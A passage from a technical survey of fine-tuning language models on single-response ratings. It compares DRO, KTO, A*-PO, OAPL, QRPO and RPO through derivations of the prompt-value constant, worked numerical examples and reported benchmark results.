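*Proximalized Preference Optimization* (2025) gets a similar safeguard by splitting the DPO loss in two. Let u be the difference in β × log-ratio between two responses, and P the chance that people prefer the first. The average DPO loss equals

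−(P − ½)u + ½[−log σ(u) − log σ(−u)]

The first part is a multiple of u, so it separates into one term for each response, and a rating of a single response can supply that term. The second part contains no judgements and pulls the two log-ratios together. DPO applies this pull only to the rated pairs, which leaves the probability of all other text undetermined. The new method approximates the pull over all responses, and in its experiments it did better than earlier methods for comparisons, thumbs and scores.

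### When one constant is good enough

Using one constant for all prompts makes each target wrong by a factor of exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between the constant and V(x). To keep this error within about 20 per cent, the gap must stay below 0.18β. If a thumbs-down is worth 0, a thumbs-up is worth 1 and β = 0.5, the limit is 0.09.

Prompts with thumbs-up rates between 0.4 and 0.6 come close to meeting this condition. A constant of 0.717 gives every liked response a factor of 1.76, while the correct factors range from 2.08 to 1.53. With rates from 0.1 to 0.9, the error depends heavily on β. At β = 5, the average constant gives a factor of 1.10 on both the hard and the easy prompt, where the correct factors are 1.20 and 1.02. At β = 0.1, it gives 2.8 on both, where the correct factors are 10 and 1.11. The approximation is therefore most accurate when the penalty is strong, which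 is also when training changes little.

KTO and BCO also work better in short runs on recent ratings of the current model than in long runs on an old log. If the rated responses came from the reference policy, all log-ratios are zero at the first step, and that step is on average an ordinary policy-gradient step. The missing V(x) then does no harm, by the earlier proof about baselines. This protection weakens as the policy moves away from the reference, and it never applies to a log of another model's responses.

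Before training, a developer can group the prompts by topic and compare the thumbs-up rates. If the rates are similar, KTO or BCO is a reasonable first choice, since neither needs an extra network or new responses. If coding questions get 40 per cent and casual conversation gets 90, the developer should reweight the examples or at least use a separate constant for each group. Even when the averages are similar, there can still be large differences between prompts on the same topic, and a developer with only one rating per prompt cannot find them by counting ratings.

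## Learning the constant with a second network

When a log contains both easy and hard prompts, each prompt needs its own constant, V(x). Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), a method from Richemond and colleagues, uses a second network that reads the prompt and estimates V(x). This network trains together with the policy on the same logged ratings. DRO needs no reward model and no new responses during training, but the developer has to store and train the extra network.

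### The loss and the training loop

At the optimum, the reward minus V(x) equals β times the log-ratio. For any rated response, the current policy and the current estimate of V(x) miss this equation by an error

e = r(x,y) − V(x) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

DRO minimises the average of ½e² over the log. The rating can be a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, a number of stars or any other score. If people disagree about a response, the squared loss uses their mean rating as the reward.

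Gradient descent changes the two networks in proportion to

value network: e × ∇V(x)

policy: β e × ∇ log π(y|x)

Training on a response with a higher rating than the two networks predict therefore raises both V(x) and the response's probability. But the policy cannot make every response to a prompt more likely, because probabilities sum to one. If nearly all responses get good ratings, V(x) has to account for those ratings.

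The factor β makes the policy learn slowly when the penalty is weak. Richemond and colleagues multiply the policy's update by 1/β to remove it, which worked better in practice. They suspect that without this rescaling the loss is much more sensitive to one network than to the other. The training loop is then:

1. Draw a batch of prompts, responses and ratings from the log.
2. Compute V(x) for each prompt, and each response's log-probability under the policy and the reference policy.
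3. Compute the error e for each example.
4. Change the value network by e × ∇V(x) and the policy by e × ∇ log π(y|x), averaged over the batch and multiplied by the learning rate.
5. Repeat with the next batch. At the end, keep the policy and discard the value network.

Implementations of DRO should use these formulas rather than the paper's pseudocode, which leaves β out of the penalty term and so matches the derivation only at β = 1.

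The loss stops pushing a response's probability up or down once the log-ratio reaches a target. On the earlier hard prompt, with a thumbs-up rate of 0.1, β = 0.5 and V(x) = 0.247, a liked response starts with an error e of 0.753. The error reaches zero at a log-ratio of 1.51, when the response is 4.5 times as likely as at the start. Past that point e is negative, and the same thumbs-up pushes the probability back down. On the easy prompt, the error reaches zero once a liked response is 1.09 times as likely. KTO, in contrast, pushes a liked response up at any log-ratio.

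### When the solution is unique

Richemond and colleagues prove that the optimal policy π* and the true prompt value together minimise the average loss. This pair is the only minimiser if the policy that produced the log, μ, can give the same set of responses as the reference policy.

The proof is short. The loss is never negative, and it is zero at the optimum. If another pair of policy and V(x) also has zero loss, then e = 0 for every response that μ can give, so

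π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / exp(V(x)/β)

for all of them. These are all the responses the reference policy can give, so their probabilities must sum to one, and only the true V(x) makes them do so. A developer can therefore train the two networks side by side without enforcing any link between them.

The condition on μ is essential. In the earlier three-response example, the reference probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the rewards are 0, 1 and 1, and β = 0.5. Suppose the third response never appears in the log. With V = 0.717, the first two responses get their correct probabilities of 0.119 and 0.528, and the third gets the remaining 0.352. But V = 1 also gives zero loss, with probabilities of 0.068, 0.3 and 0.632. Any V above about 0.5 fits the ratings perfectly, because the unrated response absorbs the remaining probability.

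In principle, a language model can produce any text, so the condition can hold for a log of unlimited size, but a real log contains only a tiny fraction of the possible responses. The theorem shows that the loss has the right target, but not how much data a developer needs to reach it.

### The best V(x) is an average

The definition of V(x) involves an average of exp(r/β), which is hard to estimate from a few responses. At β = 0.1, one thumbs-up counts about 22,000 times as much in that average as one thumbs-down, so the estimate depends almost entirely on how many rare successes the sample contains.

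DRO avoids the exponentials. For a fixed policy, the V(x) that minimises the squared error is a mean:

V^π(x) = average over logged responses of [ r(x,y) − β log (π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) ]

Before training, every log-ratio is zero, so the best V(x) is the prompt's average rating. In the three-response example, that is 0.5 if the log comes from the reference policy. As the bad response becomes less likely, its log-ratio turns negative and the best V(x) rises. At the optimum, the bracket equals 0.717 for each of the three responses, so the best V(x) is 0.717 whatever mix of responses the log contains.

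The value network's target therefore changes as the policy trains, and the network settles at the true prompt value only if the policy reaches the optimum. The hard part is now learning the policy's log-ratios.

### Why V(x) matters with old data

The earlier proof that a baseline doesn't change the average update holds only when the current policy generates the responses. DRO's responses come from μ instead, so Richemond and colleagues stress that V(x) does more than reduce noise.

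In the three-response example, raising every rating by 3 gives ratings of 3, 4 and 4. Suppose an older model wrote the log and gave the bad first response 80 per cent of the time and each good response 10 per cent. The policy still starts at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with one adjustable logit per response. Without V(x), the average first update changes the bad response's logit by +0.8, because all the ratings are positive and the policy learns to imitate the log. With V(x) = 3.2, the average rating in the log, the change is −0.16, and the bad response becomes less likely.

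The penalty also works differently with old data. DRO penalises the squared log-ratio of logged responses, whereas the KL divergence in the objective J averages log-ratios over the policy's own responses. The two penalties have the same gradient if the responses come from the current policy, but generally not otherwise. With an old log, DRO does not directly penalise changes in the probabilities of responses missing from the log.

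### How much a wrong V(x) changes the policy

A learned V(x) is never exact. Richemond and colleagues consider a policy that minimises the loss while V(x) stays fixed at a wrong value. Call this policy π_V. Then for every response

|log (π_V(y|x)/π*(y|x))| ≤ (2/β) max_y |(V^{π_V}(x) − V(x)) (1 − π_V(y|x)/μ(y|x))|

The first factor inside the maximum is the distance between the fixed V(x) and the best value for π_V. The second is the mismatch between the trained policy and the log. If the log matches the trained policy, the bound is zero and any V(x) works, which is the usual result about baselines. If the policy favours responses that are rare in the log, the ratio π_V/μ becomes large and the bound guarantees little.

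Solving their equation for π_V in the three-response example shows the direction of the error, assuming the log comes from the reference policy and covers all three responses.

| Fixed value of V | Probability of the bad response | Thumbs-up rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (too low) | 0.272 | 0.728 |
| 0.717 (correct) | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| 1 (too high) | 0.071 | 0.929 |

The policy becomes too cautious if V is too low, and moves further from the reference policy than β justifies if V is too high. At V = 0, the upper bound on the error in the log-probabilities is 1.02, and the largest actual error is 0.83.

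The same analysis shows that the best single constant for all prompts is the average of V^π(x) over prompts, and that it leads to the optimal policy if the prompt values are all equal. Richemond and colleagues also tried a version of DRO without a value network. It minimises the variance of r − β × log-ratio within each batch, which amounts to using one constant per batch. This version beat the starting model but performed less well than the two-network version.

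### The experiment

Richemond and colleagues trained two T5 models, with 770 million and 3 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback scores rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Both models had already learned to follow instructions, and their versions from before this training served as the reference policy. Google's PaLM 2 then judged pairs of responses to held-out prompts. The table shows how often the model named first won.

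| Model size | DRO against the starting model | KTO against the starting model | DRO against KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 770 million parameters | 78.9% | 67.5% | 63.4% |
| 3 billion parameters | 81.5% | 78.2% | 57.5% |

DRO's lead in the direct comparisons is well above their standard deviations, which are about one point across five sets of 1,000 prompts. But the lead shrank on the larger model.

KTO had an advantage because it was tuned over three values of β, while DRO used β = 1 throughout. Because the ratings were rescaled, this equals β = 0.5 for evenly split thumbs worth 0 and 1. KTO also had a disadvantage. It needs likes and dislikes, so the researchers created them by comparing each score with its batch average. The same response could therefore count as liked in a weak batch and disliked in a strong one, and KTO did not use the size of the scores.

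Further runs on the smaller model, with 10,000 training steps instead of 40,000, varied the design of the value network. These are win rates against the starting model:

| | One value for the whole batch | Several values |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks for the policy and V | 72.1% | 76.6% |
| One shared network | 57.6% | 55.5% |

Using separate networks made by far the largest difference. Letting V vary added 4.5 points with separate networks and nothing with shared ones. It is unclear how V varied, since the paper describes the values in one place as one per token and in another as dependent on the state.

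DRO with a single value for each batch still reached 72.1 per cent, more than KTO's best result of 67.5 on the same model. Much of DRO's lead over KTO therefore probably comes from regressing on the full scores, and only part from the learned constant. This fits the earlier finding that KTO loses only about four points when z₀ is set to 0.

The learning rate of the value network hardly mattered. Raising it fifty-fold improved the win rate from 76.8 to 79.1 per cent. The penalty weight, β, mattered more, with win rates of 70.5 per cent at β = 0.1, 78.9 at β = 1 and 76.6 at β = 5.

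Both models are tiny by today's standards, and the scores came from GPT-4 rather than users. UltraFeedback also has several scored responses for each prompt, which makes V(x) easier to learn than in a log where most prompts have only one. Richemond and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few tasks and only small models.

### DRO on larger models

In *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning*, Faye, Azzag and Lebbah (2025) reran DRO on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to compare it with their own method, which computes the constant. They report that their method does better. On Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, DRO's responses were slightly closer than KTO's to the best UltraFeedback responses. On Mistral-7B, DRO scored 0.869 for similarity in meaning, compared with 0.864 for KTO and 0.861 for supervised fine-tuning on UltraFeedback.

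DRO was also the least stable method. Its KL divergence from the reference policy kept growing during training, especially on LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but stayed low on a T5 model. One possible reason is that the squared penalty covers only logged responses, so the policy can drift from the reference on other responses. DRO may also have been poorly tuned, because Faye and colleagues used the same learning rate and β = 1 for every method and model. Their ratings were also UltraFeedback scores, so the experiment doesn't show how DRO performs on real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

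### Where the squared loss comes from

DRO applies an older idea from reinforcement learning to single responses. Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced path consistency learning for agents that take many actions in a row. Their objective rewards randomness in the policy instead of penalising departure from a reference. For d steps from state s₁, and without the usual discount on later rewards, the loss is half the square of

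V(s_{d+1}) − V(s₁) + Σ_t [ r_t − β log π(a_t|s_t) ]

where a_t is the action at step t and r_t its reward. If a whole response counts as one action and nothing follows it, this becomes r − V(x) − β log π(y|x). Replacing the log-probability with the log-ratio gives DRO's error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey, describes a successor, Trust-PCL, that penalises relative entropy (another name for the KL divergence), which brings it closer to DRO.

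Nachum and colleagues prove that a policy and a value function that satisfy the equation for every state and action must be optimal. The equation holds on any path, so the method can learn from old data as well as new. They report that it beat strong actor-critic and Q-learning methods on several benchmarks.

They also describe a single-network version that scores each action and computes V(s) by summing exponentials over all actions available at that step. This is practical for a short list of actions, but for whole responses it would be the same infeasible sum as Z(x), so DRO has to estimate V(x) another way.

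A second line of work reached nearly the same loss from a different goal. Generative flow networks build objects such as molecules step by step, and aim to produce each object with a probability proportional to its reward R instead of always producing the best one. Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, train them to minimise

[ log Z + log π(y) − log R(y) ]²

when, as with text, only one sequence of steps leads to each object. Z is a single learned number because there is only one target distribution. If R(y) is π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β), and Z depends on the prompt, this is DRO's e² divided by β². The two methods then have the same solution.

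Whitammer and colleagues prove that a policy with zero loss on every sequence samples in proportion to the reward. In their experiments, the new loss converged faster than earlier losses for these networks and gave more diverse samples. They also found that training Z with a higher learning rate than the policy helped, which agrees with the small gain Richemond and colleagues saw from training V(x) faster. However, the loss may have high variance, as *Distributional GFlowNets with Quantile Flows* (2023) points out.

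### FlowRL and reasoning models

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, brought a learned Z(x) to models that solve mathematics and programming problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning can make such models repeat one kind of solution, and trajectory balance was meant to preserve variety. The rewards come from automatic checks of the answers, and the model samples eight responses to each problem during training. The loss for one response is

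w × [ log Z(x) + (1/|y|) log (π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r̂/β ]²

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the response, and r̂ is the reward minus the mean of the eight rewards, divided by their standard deviation. The weight w corrects for small changes in the policy since it produced the response. A three-layer network computes log Z(x) from the average of the language model's internal activations on the prompt.

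Dividing by |y| prevents the gradients from exploding on long solutions, but it also weakens the penalty. Zhu and colleagues set β to 1/15, which for a 1,000-token response corresponds to a β of 1/15,000 in DRO's loss.

The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.0% | 22.7% |
| PPO | 32.0% | 43.3% |
| GRPO | 32.5% | 38.3% |
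| FlowRL | 35.6% | 48.4% |

GRPO did beat FlowRL on the AMC 2023 problems at both model sizes. On programming problems from Codeforces, a 7-billion-parameter model reached a rating of 1,549 with FlowRL, 1,403 with PPO and 1,314 with GRPO. A language model also rated FlowRL's solutions as more diverse.

### Does the learned constant help?

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), two of whom had also worked on FlowRL, cast doubt on the learned Z(x) in *GFlowRL*. They replaced log Z(x) with random draws from a bell curve with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. Average accuracy on the six mathematics benchmarks was 36.2 per cent, compared with 35.6 for the learned version. They argue that a new network cannot learn a complicated function of the prompt in the few hundred updates of a typical run, whereas the language model starts out well trained.

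They also found that FlowRL was unstable. In the public record of one run, the size of the gradient exceeded a million in 55 of 421 steps. FlowRL failed to converge on two mixture-of-experts models with 30 billion and 235 billion total parameters. Such models use only some of their parameters for each token.

This is strong evidence against the learned constant in FlowRL, but weaker evidence against it in DRO. FlowRL subtracts the mean reward of each group, so the best log Z(x) at the start of training is 0 for every prompt, and the network has almost nothing to learn beyond what r̂ already contains. The random numbers were also small next to r̂/β, which has a standard deviation of 15 within each group. The responses came from a recent version of the policy, so an error in the constant mostly adds noise. In a log of old thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with no such groups, DRO's V(x) has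 to account for the difficulty of the prompt, and errors in it bias the policy.

Liu and colleagues replace the network with the average, over the group, of

r/β − log [π_old(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

where π_old is the policy that produced the responses. Multiplied by β, this is the same average that gives the best V(x) in DRO. Their method, GFlowRL, reached 40.9 per cent on the 7-billion-parameter model. Most of the improvement over FlowRL came from limiting extreme errors, since accuracy was 37.0 per cent without that step. GFlowRL also trained stably on both mixture-of-experts models, and on the larger one it scored 83.4 per cent, against 82.4 for GRPO and 81.3 before training.

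## Computing the constant from samples or changing the reward so that it is known

DRO trains a network to estimate V(x) because nobody can add up the terms of Z(x) for every possible response. But Z(x) is also an average, the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's responses, and a sample is often enough to estimate an average. A developer can draw N responses to a prompt from the reference policy, score each one, and compute

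V̂(x) = β log [ (1/N) Σ_i exp(r(x,y_i)/β) ]

Whether this works depends on β and on how the rewards are distributed.

### Why rare high rewards dominate the average

At β = 0.1, each extra point of reward makes a response count about 22,000 times as much in the average. If the rewards of the reference policy's responses are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, nearly all of the average comes from responses with rewards around 10, and the reference policy produces one that good about once in 10^23 attempts. The true V(x) is 5, but eight samples typically give an estimate of about 1.2, and even a million give only about 3.5.

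*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* includes a calculation of the noise. For normal rewards with standard deviation s and a large sample, the standard deviation of the estimated log Z(x) is

√[ (exp(s²/β²) − 1) / N ]

At s = 1 and β = 0.1, a usable estimate needs about e^100 samples per prompt, which the paper gives as roughly 10^40 (e^100 is closer to 3 × 10^43). The same formula gives the number of samples that would bring the error in Z(x) down to about 10 per cent:

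| β, for rewards with standard deviation 1 | Samples per prompt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 172 |
| 0.5 | 5,360 |
| 0.25 | 890 million |
| 0.1 | 3 × 10^45 |

Only the ratio s/β matters. Richemond and colleagues ran DRO on ratings with standard deviation 1, mostly at β = 1. That setting corresponds to the first row, where direct sampling is possible but takes a lot of computation.

Generating responses from the optimal policy without any training involves a similar exponential. One exact method draws responses from the original model and accepts each with a probability that rises exponentially with its reward. Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* that the guaranteed limit on the number of attempts grows exponentially as the penalty weight falls.

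### Thumbs need only a rate

With rewards of 0 and 1 there is no long tail. The only unknown in Z(x) is the thumbs-up rate p(x), and a developer can estimate it by counting. Small samples still cause trouble on hard prompts. Take p(x) = 0.1 and β = 0.1, so that the true log Z(x) is 7.70 and a liked response should become 10 times as likely. Eight samples give these results:

| Thumbs-ups among eight samples | Chance of this result | Estimated log Z(x) | Factor for a liked response |
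|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 0 | 22,026 |
| 1 | 38% | 7.92 | 8 |
| 2 | 15% | 8.61 | 4 |

One success in the sample is enough for a reasonable estimate. Without any, the estimate is useless, because the target for a disliked response is then no change, and the target for the first liked response is far too high. A larger β makes the error smaller. At β = 0.5, a sample without successes gives a liked response a factor of 7.4 instead of the correct 4.5.

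### A*-PO

Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, turned this estimate into a training method for mathematics problems, where a program checks each answer and returns 1 or 0. The method, A*-PO, has two stages:

1. Before training, draw eight responses to each problem from the reference policy, check them, and store V̂(x).
2. During training, draw one response per problem from the current policy, check it, and take a gradient step on [β × log-ratio − (r − V̂(x))]².

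The loss is the same as DRO's, except that V̂(x) stays fixed and the responses are newly generated. For the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a collection of school competition problems, the first stage requires 60,000 responses, which the model can generate in parallel without computing gradients.

The two stages use different penalty weights, 0.5 for the estimate and 0.001 for training. If the reference policy solves a problem half the time, V̂(x) is about 0.717, while the prompt value for the training objective is 0.999. The difference does little harm because the current policy has just produced the responses. By the earlier proof about baselines, an error in V̂(x) then affects only the noise.

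Noise still matters. When Brantley and colleagues varied the number of samples from 1 to 32 on a 3-billion-parameter model, the reward during training rose almost steadily with more samples, but test accuracy levelled off at about eight. Lowering the first penalty weight also helped, until it reached about 1/8. As that weight approaches zero, V̂(x) approaches 1 if any of the eight answers was right and 0 otherwise. For a very large weight, it approaches the average of their rewards. *BASIS* (2026) uses the same range of values to follow a policy through training, choosing a new weight at each step.

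The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on MATH. Before training, the model scored 62.8 per cent on MATH500, a test of 500 problems.

| Method | Training time | KL divergence from the reference | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 20.5 hours | 0.133 | 74.4% |
| GRPO | 20.2 hours | 0.172 | 73.2% |
| REBEL | 14.7 hours | 0.124 | 74.6% |
| A*-PO | 11.0 hours | 0.078 | 76.2% |

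A*-PO's time includes the first stage. Its accuracy lead over REBEL is only eight problems, and on the two smaller models another method scored slightly higher. The time saving is more convincing because it appeared at every model size. GRPO sampled only two responses per problem here, fewer than usual.

The theory for A*-PO assumes that the reference policy solves every problem with probability at least v. The error from estimating V(x) then depends on the smaller of e^(1/β) − 1 and 1/v. At β = 0.001 the first is more than 10^434, but if v is 0.05 the second is only 20. This is why, in the theory, the error with 0/1 rewards does not grow exponentially as β shrinks. However, this part of the bound shrinks slowly, with the fourth root of the number of samples.

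If none of the eight answers to a problem is correct, the problem can be left out. Doing so cut the time for the second stage by 28 per cent, and accuracy was slightly higher than with all the problems. A developer who trains on user ratings should be more careful, because this rule discards 43 per cent of prompts with p(x) = 0.1, where users are mostly unhappy with the answers.

### Refreshing the reference policy

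*LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026) applies the same estimate to older responses. In its method, OAPL, a copy of the policy generates groups of responses while the policy trains on them. The copy also serves as the reference in the log-ratio. Every so often the developer replaces the copy with the latest policy and discards the old responses, so each V̂(x) comes from a single reference.

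The copy could be up to 400 updates behind the policy. On three sets of competition problems, OAPL beat a version of GRPO corrected for old data. It also matched DeepCoder, a published programming model, with about a third as many training responses. *KARL* (2026) reports stable training with OAPL on large mixture-of-experts models that search for information.

Refreshing the reference also makes V(x) much easier to estimate. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* contains a short proof that K rounds of training at penalty weight β, each starting from the previous round's optimal policy, lead to the same policy as one round at β/K. The exponents add up:

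π_ref(y|x) × exp(r/β) × … × exp(r/β) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(K r/β)

In the example with normal rewards, ten rounds at β = 1 reach the policy that is optimal at β = 0.1. Each round needs 172 samples per prompt for a 10 per cent error, or 1,720 in total. Later rounds need no more samples than the first because they sample from a policy that already produces better responses. The saving in samples depends on each round getting close to its optimum. The penalty for departing from the original model also weakens with every round, so the developer has to decide when to stop.

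### Replacing rewards with ranks

Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO) changes the reward so that it doesn't have to estimate Z(x). The new reward q(x,y) is the share of the reference policy's responses to the prompt that score no higher than y. A response that scores at least as high as 90 per cent of them gets 0.9, whatever scale the original scores used.

If the scores are continuous, so that ties are negligible, the distribution of ranks is the same for every prompt. Ten per cent of the reference policy's responses have ranks of at most 0.1, half have ranks of at most 0.5, and so on. The ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the average of exp(q/β) is a simple integral:

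Z = ∫₀¹ e^(t/β) dt = β(e^(1/β) − 1)

The prompt value V is the same for every prompt. For small β it is approximately 1 + β log β, which is 0.77 at β = 0.1. The paper recommends this approximation for β up to about 0.1. At β = 0.5 the approximation gives 0.65, while the exact value is 0.58.

The algorithm runs as follows:

1. For each prompt in the dataset, draw N responses from the reference policy and score them. The paper uses between 1 and 20.
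2. Score the dataset's own response to the prompt, and set q to the share of the N scores that are no higher.
3. Train the policy to minimise [q − V − β × log-ratio]².

At β = 0.1, a response at rank 1 should become 10 times as likely, one at rank 0.9 should become 3.7 times as likely, and one at rank 0.5 should keep only 7 per cent of its probability. The resulting policy resembles best-of-n sampling with n = 1/β + 1, which is 11 here.

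An estimated rank also has sampling error, with a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)/N). For a true rank of 0.9 and ten samples this is 0.095, which becomes 0.95 on the log-ratio scale, so the factor of 3.7 is a rough figure for any single response. But the estimated rank is correct on average, so regression over many examples can average out the errors. V̂(x), by contrast, tends to be too low when the sample misses the best responses, and that error affects every response to the prompt.

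Ranks discard the size of the differences between responses. If ten answers to one prompt are nearly identical in quality and ten answers to another range from useless to excellent, both sets get the same ranks. A developer can apply a function f to the rank q and use f(q) as the reward, with Z = ∫₀¹ exp(f(t)/β) dt. If f is the inverse of the normal distribution function, the rewards are normally distributed and Z = exp(1/(2β²)). The developer can thus choose how rewards are distributed, but the distribution is the same for every prompt. The researchers prove that for small β, a broad class of bounded, increasing functions leads to the same optimal policy. Ranks also stop distinguishing between responses once the policy is much better than the reference, since nearly every new response then has a rank of 1.

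### Most responses lose probability

QRPO's bar is a percentile, so β sets the share of the reference policy's responses that should gain probability. Only the top 23 per cent should gain at β = 0.1, the top 5 per cent at β = 0.01, and the top 1 per cent at β = 0.001.

The researchers tracked the log-ratios on a dataset that contained a better and a worse response to each prompt, with average ranks of 0.91 and 0.45. At β = 0.1, the better responses became more likely and the worse ones less likely. At β = 0.01 and below, both became less likely, as expected, because a response's rank must exceed about 0.95 at β = 0.01 for QRPO to make it more likely. DPO often makes both less likely too, but QRPO sets a specific target for how far each likelihood should fall.

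Low values of β nevertheless gave the best chat results, and one of the best models was trained at β = 0.0003. At such values, training lowers the probability of almost every response in the data and relies on the network to shift that probability to better responses. In these runs the model improved quickly at first and later deteriorated sharply. The researchers advise against such low values for models that must handle many tasks, because the damage may appear in areas that the training data don't cover. They suggest using a larger β and training for several rounds, updating the reference model between rounds.

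### QRPO's results

The main experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral, with the UltraFeedback and Magpie-Air datasets. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, scored all responses. The researchers trained 225 models with each method. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2. SimPO is a variant of DPO that uses the average log-probability per token and no reference policy.

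| Model and data | Before training | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Magpie-Air | 18.1% | 47.7% | 49.2% | 46.3% | 50.6% |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 18.1% | 39.4% | 47.0% | 39.5% | 49.8% |
| Mistral, Magpie-Air | 27.6% | 42.1% | 44.0% | 40.7% | 44.4% |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 27.2% | 38.8% | 38.8% | 31.5% | 38.8% |

QRPO was best or tied for best each time, but it led clearly only on Llama. Without the length correction, it fell behind DPO and SimPO for Mistral on Magpie-Air, at 46.6 per cent against 49.8 and 49.9. The correction matters because DPO and SimPO showed a bias towards long answers, while QRPO and REBEL, which use the scores themselves, did not. ArmoRM's developers had trained it to resist this bias, and turning its scores into comparisons may have reintroduced it.

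On LeetCode programming problems, each solution's score was the share of test cases it passed. The Llama model averaged 20.9 per cent before training. Its average rose to 32.7 per cent with QRPO, 30.2 with DPO, 26.1 with REBEL and 22.3 with SimPO, but fell to 18.8 with training to imitate correct solutions. QRPO's lead over DPO is 2.5 points, and the reported margins of error are 1.0 point for QRPO and 1.4 for DPO.

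These results are weaker evidence for absolute feedback than they appear. The Magpie-Air models in the table used a single reference response per prompt (N = 1), so the rank could only be 0 or 1, depending on whether the dataset's response scored at least as high as one response from the reference policy. The training signal was therefore a comparison, though QRPO uses it differently from DPO. Using more reference responses helped when the training responses came from the reference policy, but made little difference when the training responses came from a stronger model. The study also left out DRO, KTO and GRPO, so it doesn't show how QRPO compares with other methods for single ratings.

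*Apertus* (2025) used QRPO to train a family of open models. It drew ten reference responses per prompt and preferred a version of QRPO that adjusts for response length. For the next generation, *Apertus 1.5* (2026) instead used DPO and a form of self-distillation, though one project's change of method is little evidence that QRPO performed badly. In the online part of the new procedure, the model generates 8 or 12 responses per prompt and a judge assesses them. A developer who can do this can compare responses to the same prompt, so V(x) cancels.

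### Ranks of thumbs bring the constant back

QRPO's fixed constant depends on continuous scores. A thumbs-up ties with every other thumbs-up, so its rank is 1. A thumbs-down ties with every other thumbs-down, and its rank is 1 − p(x), the share of responses that people dislike. The average of exp(q/β) is then

Z(x) = (1 − p(x)) e^((1 − p(x))/β) + p(x) e^(1/β)

which depends on the thumbs-up rate again. The paper's appendix gives a general formula for scores with few possible values, and it reduces to this one for thumbs. The researchers recommend it for fewer than ten values, which includes five-star ratings, and estimate the share of each value by sampling. They call the effect on noise in this case an open question.

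The ranks also change what the policy learns. At β = 0.5:

| Thumbs-up rate p(x) | Liked, raw thumbs | Liked, ranks | Disliked, raw thumbs | Disliked, ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.51 | 1.20 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 1.76 | 1.46 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| 0.9 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0.15 | 0.18 |

A liked response always earns 1 more than a disliked one when the reward is the raw thumb, but only p(x) more when the reward is the rank. The policy therefore learns least from ranks on hard prompts, where a rare success should count most. Counting ties as half would make the difference ½ on every prompt, but Z(x) would still depend on p(x).

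Applying the constant for continuous scores to thumbs ratings would be worse. With a thumbs-up rate of 0.1, a disliked response has a rank of 0.9. At β = 0.1, that is above the fixed bar of 0.77, so training would make the disliked response 3.7 times as likely. A developer with thumbs ratings should keep them raw and estimate p(x).

### Summing over logged responses only

Faye and colleagues' method, Reward Partitioning Optimization (RPO), needs no new samples. It computes the constant from the rated responses already in the log. The formula in Faye and colleagues is

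Ẑ(x) = Σ_j π_ref(y_j|x) exp(r(x,y_j)/β)

where the sum covers the logged responses to prompt x. The policy then learns by regression towards a log-ratio of r/β − log Ẑ(x).

The true Z(x) has the same terms, but for every possible response. If the log contains only one response, the target probability is

π_ref(y|x) exp(r/β) / [π_ref(y|x) exp(r/β)] = 1

The rating cancels out, so one-star and five-star responses both have a target probability of 1. The method therefore trains the model to imitate every response in the log.

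Using several responses per prompt reduces the problem but does not remove it. The target probabilities of the logged responses still add up to 1, so no probability is left for any other text. Suppose the reference policy gives two logged responses probabilities of e^(−100) and e^(−150), which are plausible for long texts, and their ratings are 0 and 1 at β = 1. The target log-ratios are then about 100 and 101, so training should make both responses vastly more likely, and the ratings hardly matter. If the logged responses came from the reference policy, replacing π_ref(y_j|x) in the sum with one divided by the number of responses would give the ordinary sampling estimate.

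The experiments use UltraFeedback, which has four responses per prompt, so they don't test the one-response case. On Mistral-7B, RPO scored 0.881 for similarity in meaning to the best UltraFeedback responses, and DRO scored 0.869. GPT-4o chose RPO's response over DRO's in 88.9 per cent of comparisons on UltraFeedback prompts, but in 52 to 59 per cent on four other benchmarks.

The formula probably does not explain these results. Faye and colleagues also trained with only 25 per cent of each prompt's responses, which leaves one of UltraFeedback's four. The formula implies that the ratings should then have no effect, yet RPO on Mistral-7B still beat supervised fine-tuning in 85.1 per cent of comparisons. They also report that the policy stayed close to the reference, although the targets would move it extremely far away. The code may differ from the printed formula, or training may stop long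 before the policy gets near the targets.

Another result supports this. Faye and colleagues conclude that having fewer responses per prompt consistently hurts performance, but all six models had a slightly higher win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, with 75 per cent of the responses than with all of them. Removing the constant lowered Mistral-7B's win rate against supervised fine-tuning only from 88.6 to 86.7 per cent. Anyone who wants to use RPO should first check how the code computes Ẑ(x).

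### New responses need a score

A*-PO, OAPL and QRPO all need scores for responses that no user has seen. A program can score mathematics and code, and QRPO's chat experiments used a reward model. A log of human ratings doesn't provide these scores. A user's thumbs-up on one answer doesn't show how often people would like the reference policy's other answers to the same prompt.

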